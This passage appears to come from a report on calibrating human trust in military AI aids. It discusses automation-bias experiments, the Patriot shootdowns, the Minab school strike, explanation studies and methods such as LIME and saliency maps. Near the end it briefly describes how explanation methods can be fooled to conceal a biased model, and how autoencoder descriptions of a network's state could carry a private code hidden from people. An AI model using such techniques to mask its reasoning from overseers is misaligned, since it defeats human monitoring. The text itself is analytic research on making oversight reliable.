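| What the operator does | Correct on clear images | Correct under snow | Correct overall |
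|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the system | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Always accepts its answer | 95% | 60% | 91.5% |
| Overrides it only under snow | 95% | 75% | 93% |

Always accepting the system's answer gives an accuracy of 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.915. Overriding it only under snow gives 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.93, which is 15 more correct answers in every thousand. An operator who knows only the system's overall record will miss that gain, because 91.5% is better than 75%, so the sensible policy is to accept every answer.

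To get the extra 1.5 points, the operator must recognise a snowy image, know that the system is right about 60% of such images, and know that their own judgement is better. Mistakes in recognising the snowy images are expensive. Let q be the share of snowy images that the operator overrides and f the share of clear images that the operator overrides by mistake. Then

overall accuracy (%) = 91.5 + 1.5q − 18f

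Overriding the AI on a clear image lowers expected accuracy on that image by 20 points, and clear images are nine times as common as snowy ones. An operator who catches every snowy image therefore loses the whole gain by overriding one clear image in twelve, so some routine acceptance is sensible. Lee and See cite Moray's argument that an operator can monitor optimally and still miss some failures, because checking also takes effort.

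Being able to judge individual answers would help the operator more. If the operator's mistakes are unrelated to the system's, at least one of them is right on about 97.9% of images. An explanation that reliably showed which one was right would raise accuracy by over six points, compared with 1.5 for knowing about snow. This is the best case, and experiments would have to show whether real explanations come close to it.

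The operator can arrive at the 93% without knowing anything about the system's objective. Two systems could both produce the figures in the table even if one had learned to recognise launchers and the other the convoys they travel in. As long as launchers stay in convoys, the operator should treat the two systems identically and will be equally well calibrated towards both. Once launchers start travelling alone, the 95% no longer holds for the second system, and being well calibrated does not alert the operator to the change.

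If somebody tests both systems on lone launchers, the table will have another column, and operators can learn to override the second system on lone launchers too. Calibrated trust can therefore limit the damage from a wrong objective, but only after someone has found the situations where the error matters.

### How readily people give way to an aid

The calculation assumes that the operator knows the relevant accuracies and acts on them. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) studied how people respond to an aid when they know much less. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative, except that those in Russia and China covered only urban adults.

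Participants had to decide whether an aeroplane belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They first had five practice rounds with no time limit and immediate feedback. In the ten test rounds that followed, they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer, and some or all of the aircraft's features were obscured. After each test answer, most participants received a recommendation and could change their answer, while a control group received no advice. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the recommendation came from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether it was correct, and whether the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing.

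Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. That figure includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with them, so they probably switched more often when the adviser disagreed. With an AI adviser, the estimated probability of switching was 20% among people with the least background in AI, 25% among those with a moderate amount and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

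How often people switched also depended on their skill at the task. When the adviser was an AI, people who got every practice round wrong switched over 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every round right. These top scorers switched about 20% of the time when the AI was described as extensively tested and 16% when it was described as still in testing. Low scorers switched at much the same rate whichever description they read, although they most needed to know how far to trust the adviser and the description was their only evidence about it.

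Switching is an imperfect measure of automation bias, because changing a wrong answer to a right one is a good use of an adviser. Horowitz and Kahn partly address this by comparing switches that corrected a mistake with switches that introduced one. Among participants who had done badly during practice, the share of switches that helped was about 50% for those with little background in AI and nearly 70% for those with the most. This is better evidence for calibration than the curve. It also suggests that training operators in AI could help, although the experimenters did not assign participants their background in AI.

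The upper end of the curve is based on few people. Three quarters of the answers came from people who scored below about 0.31 on an index of AI background that ran up to 0.86, and only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly. The participants were also members of the public. Horowitz and Kahn defend this choice by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft and that there is no reason to expect them to do it differently from the public. That is plausible for the visual task, but a trained crew would also have rules, superiors and experience with its equipment.

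### The operator's decision and the commander's

An operator decides whether to act on one output, while a commander decides whether to field the system for a mission and so sets the conditions under which operators will make thousands of such decisions.

In a winter campaign where half the images show snow, an operator who always accepted the same recognition system's answers would be right 77.5% of the time, barely better than an operator working alone. Overriding the system on snow images would raise this to 85%. The commander therefore needs to know how often each kind of image will occur on the mission and whether operators will have time to override the system.

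A real system may be less accurate than the people it assists. The Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir supplies to the US military, combines intelligence and helps to select targets. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times cites, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Those figures are old, and Maven may have improved since. An operator who cared only about accuracy would ignore a system with those error rates. The reason to field it would be speed, and only a commander can decide how many extra errors to accept in exchange.

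Commanders also influence how well operators monitor a system. Lee and See describe experiments in which people whose only task was to watch automation detected almost all its failures, while people who also had other tasks missed many when the automation was highly reliable. Experienced pilots did no better. In a flight simulation, returning one automated task to the operators for ten minutes substantially improved their detection of later failures. Staffing and rosters may therefore improve calibration as much as any feature of the display.

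Parasuraman and Riley call it "automation abuse" when designers automate functions, and managers introduce the results, without due regard for the effect on human performance. The operator is left with whatever the machine does not do, which can promote both misuse and disuse.

The system's objective matters more directly to the commander than to the operator. An operator can often manage with a list of situations in which the system performs badly, but a commander who sends it on a new kind of mission needs to know how it will behave in situations missing from that list. That behavior depends on the objective the system learned.

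### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down friendly aircraft, including a British Tornado, in two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the system meant to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. They describe a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid. The established practice of defaulting to the automated settings helped the error spread.

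That last detail makes this less clearly a case of misuse than it first appears. If a unit routinely leaves the system on its automated settings, crews will rely on it whatever they think of it. Better calibrated crews might then have acted no differently, and the decision that needed changing was made by whoever set the routine.

An explanation could have helped if it had shown the crew why the system classified the aircraft as a threat. For example, a message that the track resembled a missile's and that no friendly signal had arrived might have prompted someone to ask whether the identification equipment was working. The crew would also have needed to know that a missing signal is weak evidence, and to have had the time and authority to hold fire. The explanation would not have needed to reveal a hidden objective, because engineers had designed the Patriot to destroy incoming threats and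 it had misidentified the aircraft as one.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, while Iranian state media reported 182.

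The Pentagon has not published an account of the causes. Within two weeks of the strike, officials told reporters of a preliminary finding that the United States was responsible, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). An official cited by the broadcaster KEYT said the findings of an independent investigation reached US Central Command in April. Those findings were still unreleased when O'Connor wrote on 26 November, so what follows relies on leaks and anonymous sources.

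Those sources agree that the intelligence was out of date. The military believed the site was a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, which reported that an analyst had noticed changes there years earlier, but others missed the note and the relevant computer systems did not communicate. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) recounts that three sources told CNN officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The Pentagon's software for developing targets already included alerts to do so.

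AI's role is less clear. Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026) reports that officials involved in the unreleased review told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI had contributed, along with old satellite imagery and staffing cuts. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. The retired general David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). These accounts can all be true, because software can process an old record exactly as its designers intended and still recommend a school.

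An explanation that listed the recommendation's sources and their dates would have shown a reviewer that the imagery was years old. But if CNN's sources are right, officials already had warnings that it was old and went ahead. Even a perfect explanation of Maven's recommendation could not have mentioned the analyst's note if Maven had no access to it. A rule that blocked any target until somebody had rechecked old intelligence might have dealt with both failures, and it would not have depended on how much anyone trusted the software.

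The pace of the campaign made such checks harder. US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds, although many teams presumably worked in parallel. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence behind each target, and that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many targets as possible. People chose that aim openly, so finding it didn't require an audit for hidden objectives. Former officials also told O'Connor that the AI systems largely performed as programmed, though the Pentagon's findings may complicate that account.

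A commander had to decide whether to run a campaign at that speed, and that decision called for evidence about results across many strikes. Shabibi (2026) argues in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that there is no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on preventing civilian casualties, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the answer afterwards. Lewis argues that a military that doesn't assess the effects of its AI-assisted strikes can't say whether its tools are making things better or worse.

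## Whether explanations calibrate trust

To test whether explanations calibrate trust, experimenters have to measure both how often people accept a system's right answers and how often they reject its wrong ones. If explanations only make people more willing to agree, people will accept more right answers and more wrong ones, and their accuracy will still rise as long as the system is usually right. Whether people like an explanation is a separate matter. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes an explanation's plausibility (how coherent and understandable people find it) from its utility (whether it helps them achieve a goal such as deciding accurately).

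### What DARPA's teams found

In 2021 Turek summarised the lessons of the DARPA programme's user studies. Users preferred systems that gave explanations with their decisions over systems that gave only decisions. Explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for an explanation to help. They helped more when the AI was wrong, and were particularly valuable in unusual cases. Interpreting explanations took mental effort, which could hinder performance.

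Turek gives no effect sizes for these findings and cites a May 2019 report on the programme's first phase. Users' preference for explanations is weak evidence of calibration, because people could prefer explanations that lead them to follow more bad advice. The finding that explanations help more when the AI is wrong is much closer to what calibration requires, but Turek doesn't specify whether "help" means understanding the system better, making a better decision, or something in between. Later experiments that counted people's decisions mostly had less encouraging results.

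A study by the Rutgers team and GE Healthcare tested software that looked for a pneumothorax, a collapsed lung that is common among battlefield casualties, and explained its answer by showing examples of what it had learned. Radiologists could predict the software's answer better than they could predict the patient's condition. They had evidently learned a lot about the software, but a radiologist who can predict its answer must still decide whether that answer is right.

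Turek also reports that when a Berkeley team let users advise a self-driving system through written rules, the car became safer and trust rose much more than with explanations alone. Trust should rise when a car becomes safer, but Turek doesn't report whether it rose by the right amount.

### Watching an agent play a war game

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) describes one of the Oregon State team's experiments in detail. The team asked 124 people to make sense of an agent that had learned a simple strategy game. The agent controlled a tank in the middle of a map and had to attack an object in one of the four quadrants around it. It gained points for damaging or destroying enemies and lost points when it or friendly objects were damaged.

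For each possible action a in a situation s, the agent estimates the total future reward, written Q(s, a), and it takes the action with the highest estimate. A single total gives a viewer no reason for the choice. The team therefore split the reward into six types, such as "enemy fort destroyed" and "friendly fort damaged". The agent learned a separate estimate for each type c, and these add up to the total:

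Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a), summed over all types c

The interface drew each of these estimates as a bar. In an invented example, attacking a big fort scores +120 for harm to enemies and −30 for harm to friends, while attacking a small fort scores +70 and −10. The totals are 90 and 60, so the agent attacks the big fort. A viewer can see that it accepted more harm to friends in return for more harm to enemies. The agent uses these same numbers to choose, so the bars are not an approximation fitted afterwards.

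The interface could also display saliency maps. To make them, the software altered the game state slightly, for example by removing a tank, turning a friend into an enemy or changing an object's health by 30%. It then brightened the objects whose alteration changed a bar the most.

One group of participants saw only the game, a second also saw the maps, a third also saw the bars, and a fourth saw the game with both. The team excluded computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course, though 78% of participants had at least ten hours' experience of similar games. Participants tried to predict each of 14 decisions before they saw it. At the end they described how the agent worked, and the researchers scored the descriptions against a rubric.

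Only the group with both displays scored significantly higher than the group with neither (p = 0.005). People seem to have learned different things from the two displays. Of the 46 participants who wrote that the agent was maximising its score, 36 had seen the bars. Of the 15 who noticed that it behaved differently when it was close to dying, 10 had seen the maps. One decision depended on how much weight the agent gave to its own health, and everyone who saw only the bars predicted it wrongly.

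Either display may still have helped on its own. When the team pooled everyone who had seen the bars, with or without maps, that group did better than everyone else (p = 0.012). The same comparison for the maps gave weaker evidence of a benefit (p = 0.086). With about 31 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, spotted a flaw in the agent's estimates. The agent predicted heavy penalties for hitting its own side, although by then it appeared to do so only when it had no other option. It had formed those estimates during training, when it was still making random moves, some of which hit its own side. The explanation helped ordinary people find a real fault, but only about one in eight of those who saw the bars noticed it.

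More information also had drawbacks. At three of the decisions, people with both displays made the worst predictions and people with neither made the best. Having both displays added more time than the sum of what the bars and the maps each added alone. People with both displays ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined, even though they had eight minutes for almost every decision. No group got better at predicting as the session went on.

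Dodge, Anderson and colleagues came to think that people needed a procedure as well as a display. In *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, they adapted the after-action review, which the US Army devised in the mid-1970s. In their version, an assessor predicts what the agent should do, watches what it does, uses the explanations to work out why, and writes down what to learn from it. They tested this on experienced gamers with no background in AI, who looked for flaws in an agent that played a version of StarCraft 2. All the participants had the same explanations, but only some followed the procedure. Those who did averaged 13.2 problem reports each, compared with 6.3 for the others. They also found more of the agent's ten known flaws, and a larger share of their reports were correct.

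Both groups had explanations, so the difference came from the procedure. The result is promising for testers, who can review a recorded mission at leisure, but an operator could hardly go through the same steps for each recommendation during a mission.

### Confidence scores compared with explanations

The Oregon State experiments measured how well people understood an agent, but not whether they would rely on it at the right moments. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested reliance directly in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. In their study, 72 online workers predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. For each of 40 cases, participants gave their own answer and then chose between it and the AI's. The cases were spread evenly from ones where the AI was nearly guessing to ones where it was almost certain. Some participants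 saw the AI's confidence, stated as how many times out of ten it was right on similar people.

Without that statement, participants chose the AI's answer about equally often regardless of its confidence. With it, they chose the AI's answer much more often when its confidence was above 80%, and somewhat less often when it was below 60%. This is the kind of calibration that Lee and See recommend. The statement had this effect even when participants had to delegate the case without seeing the AI's answer.

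However, their decisions were no more accurate. Participants working alone were right 65% of the time and the AI was right 75% of the time, and the AI was more accurate at every level of confidence. The cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people. Good calibration therefore helped participants see when to doubt the AI, but they had no better answer of their own to use instead.

In a second experiment, participants saw a chart instead of a confidence score. The chart explained the AI's prediction by showing how far each of eight attributes, such as age or occupation, pushed it up or down. At every level of AI confidence, people who saw the chart chose the AI's answer about as often as people who saw neither a chart nor a score. Only nine people took part, so this is weak evidence that such explanations have no effect, but it suggests that any effect was smaller than that of the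 confidence score.

More recent experiments have produced conflicting results about confidence. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), displaying the AI's confidence significantly improved the calibration of people's reliance, while written explanations produced a small change that could have been due to chance. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), which studied people answering questions with AI help, found that confidence was a poor predictor of whether they switched to the AI's answer, and that the quality of the explanation mattered a good deal. A confidence score is also useful only if it is accurate. Zhang and colleagues checked that theirs matched how often the model was right, and warn that many models' scores do not.

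### Advice from language models and drone alerts

Bansal and colleagues (2021) ran one of the best-known tests of whether explanations help people and AI do better together than either does alone. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports that the explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. Mishra and colleagues then ran their own experiment with a modern language model.

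Researchers asked 240 adults in Germany and Austria to judge whether used cars were reasonably priced or too expensive. Three car experts supplied the correct answers. The advice came from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and the researchers chose the listings so that it was right exactly 75% of the time. Half the participants also read the model's explanation. Separately, half saw two further verdicts from the model, one based only on the photographs and one based only on the specifications.

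Explanations raised accuracy by about three percentage points because participants accepted more of the right advice. They were no better at rejecting wrong advice. Seeing the model's two separate verdicts also led participants to accept more right advice, but they rejected significantly less of the wrong advice. The model was no more likely to be right when its verdicts agreed than when they conflicted, yet participants treated agreement as a reason to follow the model's advice and ignored disagreement.

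Too little reliance was a bigger problem in this experiment than too much. Participants overrode right advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in only 9.7%. Accepting every recommendation would have given a score of 75%, but even the group with the fullest display scored 66.9%. Agreeing more often therefore helped participants, but it did not mean they were judging the advice better.

Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, studied a task closer to military work. Their 57 participants, all with some experience of AI, checked alerts from software that detects cyberattacks on drones. The software was correct on 14 of the 20 alerts. The researchers included wrong verdicts with high confidence scores and correct verdicts with low ones, so that participants could not rely on the score alone. One group had no explanations.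 Another had a dashboard with feature attributions, counterfactuals and a tool for changing the inputs to see how the verdict changed. The third could ask a chatbot about the same evidence.

| Experiment | Display | Used right advice | Resisted wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues | No explanation | 69.9% | 40.0% | about 62% |
| Mishra and colleagues | Explanation | 74.6% | 37.7% | about 65% |
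| Nguyen and colleagues | No explanation | 35% | 57% | 62% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 74% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Chatbot | 48% | 11% | 71% |

The two teams calculate these rates differently. Mishra and colleagues count every case in which the advice was right or wrong. Nguyen and colleagues count how often people gave up a wrong first answer for right advice, and how often they kept a right first answer despite wrong advice. Their results can therefore be compared within each experiment but not between the two.

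The chatbot result is the most worrying for anyone planning to give operators a conversational assistant. Participants rated the chatbot slightly more useful than the dashboard. But when they had started with the right answer and the software was wrong, they kept their answer only 11% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent summaries made the verdicts easier to accept without checking the data. With only 19 people in each group, the exact figures are uncertain, but the fall from 57% is very large.

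Accuracy improved in both experiments because the AI was usually right. Let a be the share of advice that is right, g the rise in how often people follow right advice, and l the fall in how often they reject wrong advice. Then

change in accuracy = a × g − (1 − a) × l

In the car experiment, the separate verdicts raised people's accuracy by 4.9 points when the AI was right (g) and lowered it by 6.1 points when the AI was wrong (l). With an AI that is right 75% of the time (a), that is a net gain of about 2.2 points. If people kept the same habits with a less accurate AI, the gain would vanish at about 55% AI accuracy. At 30%, which is above Maven's reported accuracy in bad weather, people would lose about 2.8 points. The explanations in the same experiment lowered people's accuracy by only 2.3 points when the AI was wrong, a loss that could have been zero, and they would break even with an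 AI that was right a third of the time.

On this evidence, explanations now mainly change how much people rely on AI and do little to help them tell right advice from wrong. With a more accurate model, people's extra agreement with the AI is more valuable, but the remaining errors are no easier to spot.

### Military cadets and wrong advice

Most of these participants were students, online workers or members of the public. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the aircraft-identification task from Horowitz and Kahn's survey to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

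In the easier rounds, where participants could work out the answer from the picture, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These are shares of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. Each group failed to switch to right advice in roughly 45% of trials, although that figure could reflect confidence in a first answer as much as distrust of the AI.

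Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source of the advice was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing. The description made little difference to the comparison group. The researchers assigned the descriptions at random, but in real operations a system's test record should be one of the best guides to its reliability, and using it doesn't require an explanation of individual outputs.

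Military training may explain the difference, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets knew more about AI and had practice scores of 77%, compared with 52% for the public. They also took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did. In the adjusted comparison, neither practice scores nor AI background had a significant effect, which leaves the cause open. Nobody in this experiment saw an explanation, so it can't show whether explanations would have made the cadets more or less careful.

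### Averages over hundreds of experiments

Results vary so much between tasks that any one experiment could mislead. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers put less effort into both.

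The relative skill of people and AI mattered much more. One team in Vaccaro and colleagues' collection used the same set-up for several tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. People classifying birds were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If they are right, training operators to recognise vehicles may improve calibration more than the display does.

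The same researchers have since built a version that updates itself, using AI agents to find studies and extract results. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers only generative AI and, by 26 October 2026, included 1,955 results from 420 papers. The overall pattern is the same. People with AI help outperformed people alone by about half a standard deviation, but fell about a third of one short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

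This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). This is the best statistical evidence in favour of explanations, but it is compatible with the car experiment. If the AI is better than the person, anything that makes the person agree with it more often will produce such a gain, and the analysis doesn't separate correct advice from incorrect advice. Vaccaro and colleagues also call this part of their work exploratory, because the experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways.

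### When the user can check the answer

Some experiments do find that explanations help people make better decisions. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) offers one theory of what sets these experiments apart. It argues that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. By this argument, an account of the AI's reasoning is not enough, and most tasks don't allow easy verification however good the explanation is. In practical terms, an explanation helps when it makes checking an answer take less effort than redoing the task.

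Somebody who receives a recommendation has reason to check it when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, d is the share of wrong recommendations that the check would catch, L is the loss from acting on a wrong one, and c is the time and effort the check takes. A good explanation lowers c or raises d.

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports the clearest success, in two randomised experiments. In one, factory workers looked for defective electronic products, and in the other, radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays. Everyone received a score from the AI, and some also received a heatmap showing which parts of the image contributed to the score. People with the heatmap did better. A worker can check the highlighted spot for a defect, which is quicker than searching the whole product again.

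When the task is predicting a stranger's income, d is close to zero. The chart in Zhang and colleagues' second experiment might show that a person's occupation raised the prediction, but it doesn't show what that person earned. Pricing a used car falls somewhere in between, because an explanation can direct a buyer to a dent in a photograph, but the buyer still needs to know what a dented car is worth.

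The drone alert results are harder to explain with this theory. Participants who had plenty of tools for examining each verdict resisted wrong verdicts less often than people who had none. This may be because most of the tools gave information about the software rather than the drone. Changing an input, for example, shows how the verdict would change but not whether an attack took place.

A written explanation may also make people feel that the checking has already happened. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026), people judged factual claims with AI help and could easily open the underlying evidence. They used the evidence in every version of the experiment, but less often when they also had a written explanation. They went back to it when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. In the formula, a fluent explanation can lower a reader's estimate of p without changing p.

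Links to sources seem to calibrate trust better than explanations do. *Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased people's reliance on a language model, while sources helped them reject its wrong answers. Readers can check an answer against a source, whereas an explanation from the same model may repeat its mistake.

Designers can also change people's behaviour without improving the explanation. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested cognitive forcing, in which the interface makes people stop and think before they accept advice. According to Mishra and colleagues, this reduced over-reliance but required more effort, and *Is That Clear?* notes that users tend to rate such designs less favourably. A programme that scores explanations partly on user satisfaction, as DARPA's did, could therefore give a lower score to a design that reduces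 over-reliance.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) instead asked when people find it worthwhile to engage with an explanation. According to *Is That Clear?*, making verification more worthwhile, which corresponds to a higher L or a lower c, can reduce over-reliance. *AI, Take the Wheel* draws a related lesson from the 2023 work, that explanations help most when they show where and why the AI might fail.

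The proposal about easy checking should therefore add that the check has to concern the world and not only the model, and that the user has to carry it out. Skill also matters, since the factory workers and radiologists were doing their own jobs, while the online workers who predicted incomes were not. A highlighted defect would not help someone much if they didn't know what a sound product looked like.

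A heatmap over a suspected missile launcher resembles the factory case because the drone operator can look at the vehicle. A target recommendation assembled from imagery, intercepted signals and written reports is more like the income prediction, unless the operator can open the sources. Opening them takes time. People in the car experiment had to spend at least 20 seconds on each listing, and Oregon State's participants had up to eight minutes for most decisions. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft. These experiments have not yet shown that soldiers working at that speed would use an explanation to check anything.

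## Whether an explanation reports what the model computed

An explanation can help people make better decisions even if it misreports how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, therefore distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's output. Researchers often conflate the two.

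Suppose the convoy-following drone banks left because a line of trucks has turned left. The message "launcher moving left" would be plausible, since it would convince most operators, but unfaithful, since the drone was responding to trucks. A printout of every multiplication the network performed would be faithful but not plausible, because no operator could understand it.

Experiments with users can't settle whether an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains its answers by highlighting parts of a text. It highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Asking users to rate faithfulness doesn't work either, because anyone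 able to judge it would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simpler than the model loses information, so it will be wrong about some inputs. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs.

### How LIME fits a simple model around one input

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is one of the best-known post hoc methods, meaning methods that explain a model after somebody has trained it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work on any classifier, using only the model's inputs and outputs. For an image, it works as follows:

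1. The software divides the image into patches of similar pixels.
2. It makes many altered copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. It runs the model on every copy and records the output.
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
5. It fits a simple model to the recorded outputs, usually a sum in which each visible patch adds or subtracts a fixed amount.
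6. It shows the user the patches that contribute most.

In mathematical terms, the explanation ξ of an input x is

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g) ]

Here f is the original model, G is a family of simple models, and g is one member of it. Ω(g) measures how complicated g is, and L measures how badly g imitates f near x:

L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over the altered copies z. Each z′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which patches are visible in that copy, and π_x(z) is the copy's weight. Ribeiro and colleagues limit explanations to K patches by setting Ω to infinity for any that use more.

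LIME can expose serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94% of messages it hadn't seen. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. This fault couldn't be seen from the accuracy figure. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

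LIME can also mislead because the simple model may not match the original, even close to the input. Suppose a drone turns towards a group of vehicles if it detects either a launcher or a line of trucks, and its output is 1 when it turns and 0 when it doesn't. If the four combinations of launcher and trucks being present or absent have equal weight, the best-fitting sum gives the launcher and the trucks 0.67 each.

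| Launcher | Trucks | Drone's output | Output of the fitted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Visible | 1 | 1.33 |
| Visible | Greyed out | 1 | 0.67 |
| Greyed out | Visible | 1 | 0.67 |
| Greyed out | Greyed out | 0 | 0 |

An operator who saw two equal bars would expect the output to halve if the launcher left the convoy, but it wouldn't change at all. A drone that added the two together, with half its output coming from each, would also produce two equal bars, but its output would halve in that case.

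Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest showing users how well the simple model fits the altered copies. They also note that no selection of patches can explain why a model classifies photographs as "retro" if the reason is their sepia tint, a problem that measuring fit wouldn't solve. The random choice of copies adds uncertainty, which *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook.

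These errors of approximation are unintentional, but a developer may also want to hide something. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that LIME and SHAP, a related method, can give innocent-looking explanations for a biased classifier. Researchers have since worked on versions that are harder to fool, such as *SHLIME* (2025). A buyer should still be wary of treating explanations that show no bias as proof that a supplier's model is unbiased.

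### Saliency maps and randomised networks

If a saliency map reflects what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested several popular methods this way in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output, and compared the maps before and after.

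Maps based on plain gradients, which measure how much a tiny change in each pixel would affect the output, changed substantially. So did maps from GradCAM, which uses the network's last convolutional layer. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM barely changed. Even when the network retained nothing it had learned, they still showed a neat outline of the bird in the picture. Adebayo and colleagues point out that an edge detector, a filter that involves no training, produces strikingly similar pictures.

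A further test used networks trained on shuffled labels, which they could only memorise. Each network got over 95% of its training examples right but did no better than guessing on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as a viewer would expect from a network that could read it.

Some methods produced maps that an analyst comparing them by eye could easily have mistaken for sound ones. With integrated gradients, the outline of the bird survived several rounds of randomisation, but the map's division of pixels into those for and against the answer quickly became unrelated to the original.

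Researchers have since disputed how general these results are. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of such checks depends on the task and the data. It used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and gave visibly different maps for trained and random networks. A picture of one bird may be a poor test, since it contains only one thing to highlight.

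Newer designs also do better. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image classifier called HiT, whose own saliency maps change greatly when the researchers randomise its parameters. This is a minimum requirement, because it shows that the maps depend on the model but not that they represent it accurately. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want "inherently interpretable" models to face the same tests as any others.

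Other recent methods try to put a network's internal state into words. In a natural language autoencoder, one network describes the state in text and another tries to reconstruct the state from that text. A good reconstruction shows that the text carries information about the state, which is more than a saliency map offers. But *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the two networks could in principle reconstruct the state perfectly using a private code that looks like gibberish to people. A readable description, such as "the model is deciding to soften bad news", could also be highly plausible but unfaithful.

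### The written reasoning of language models

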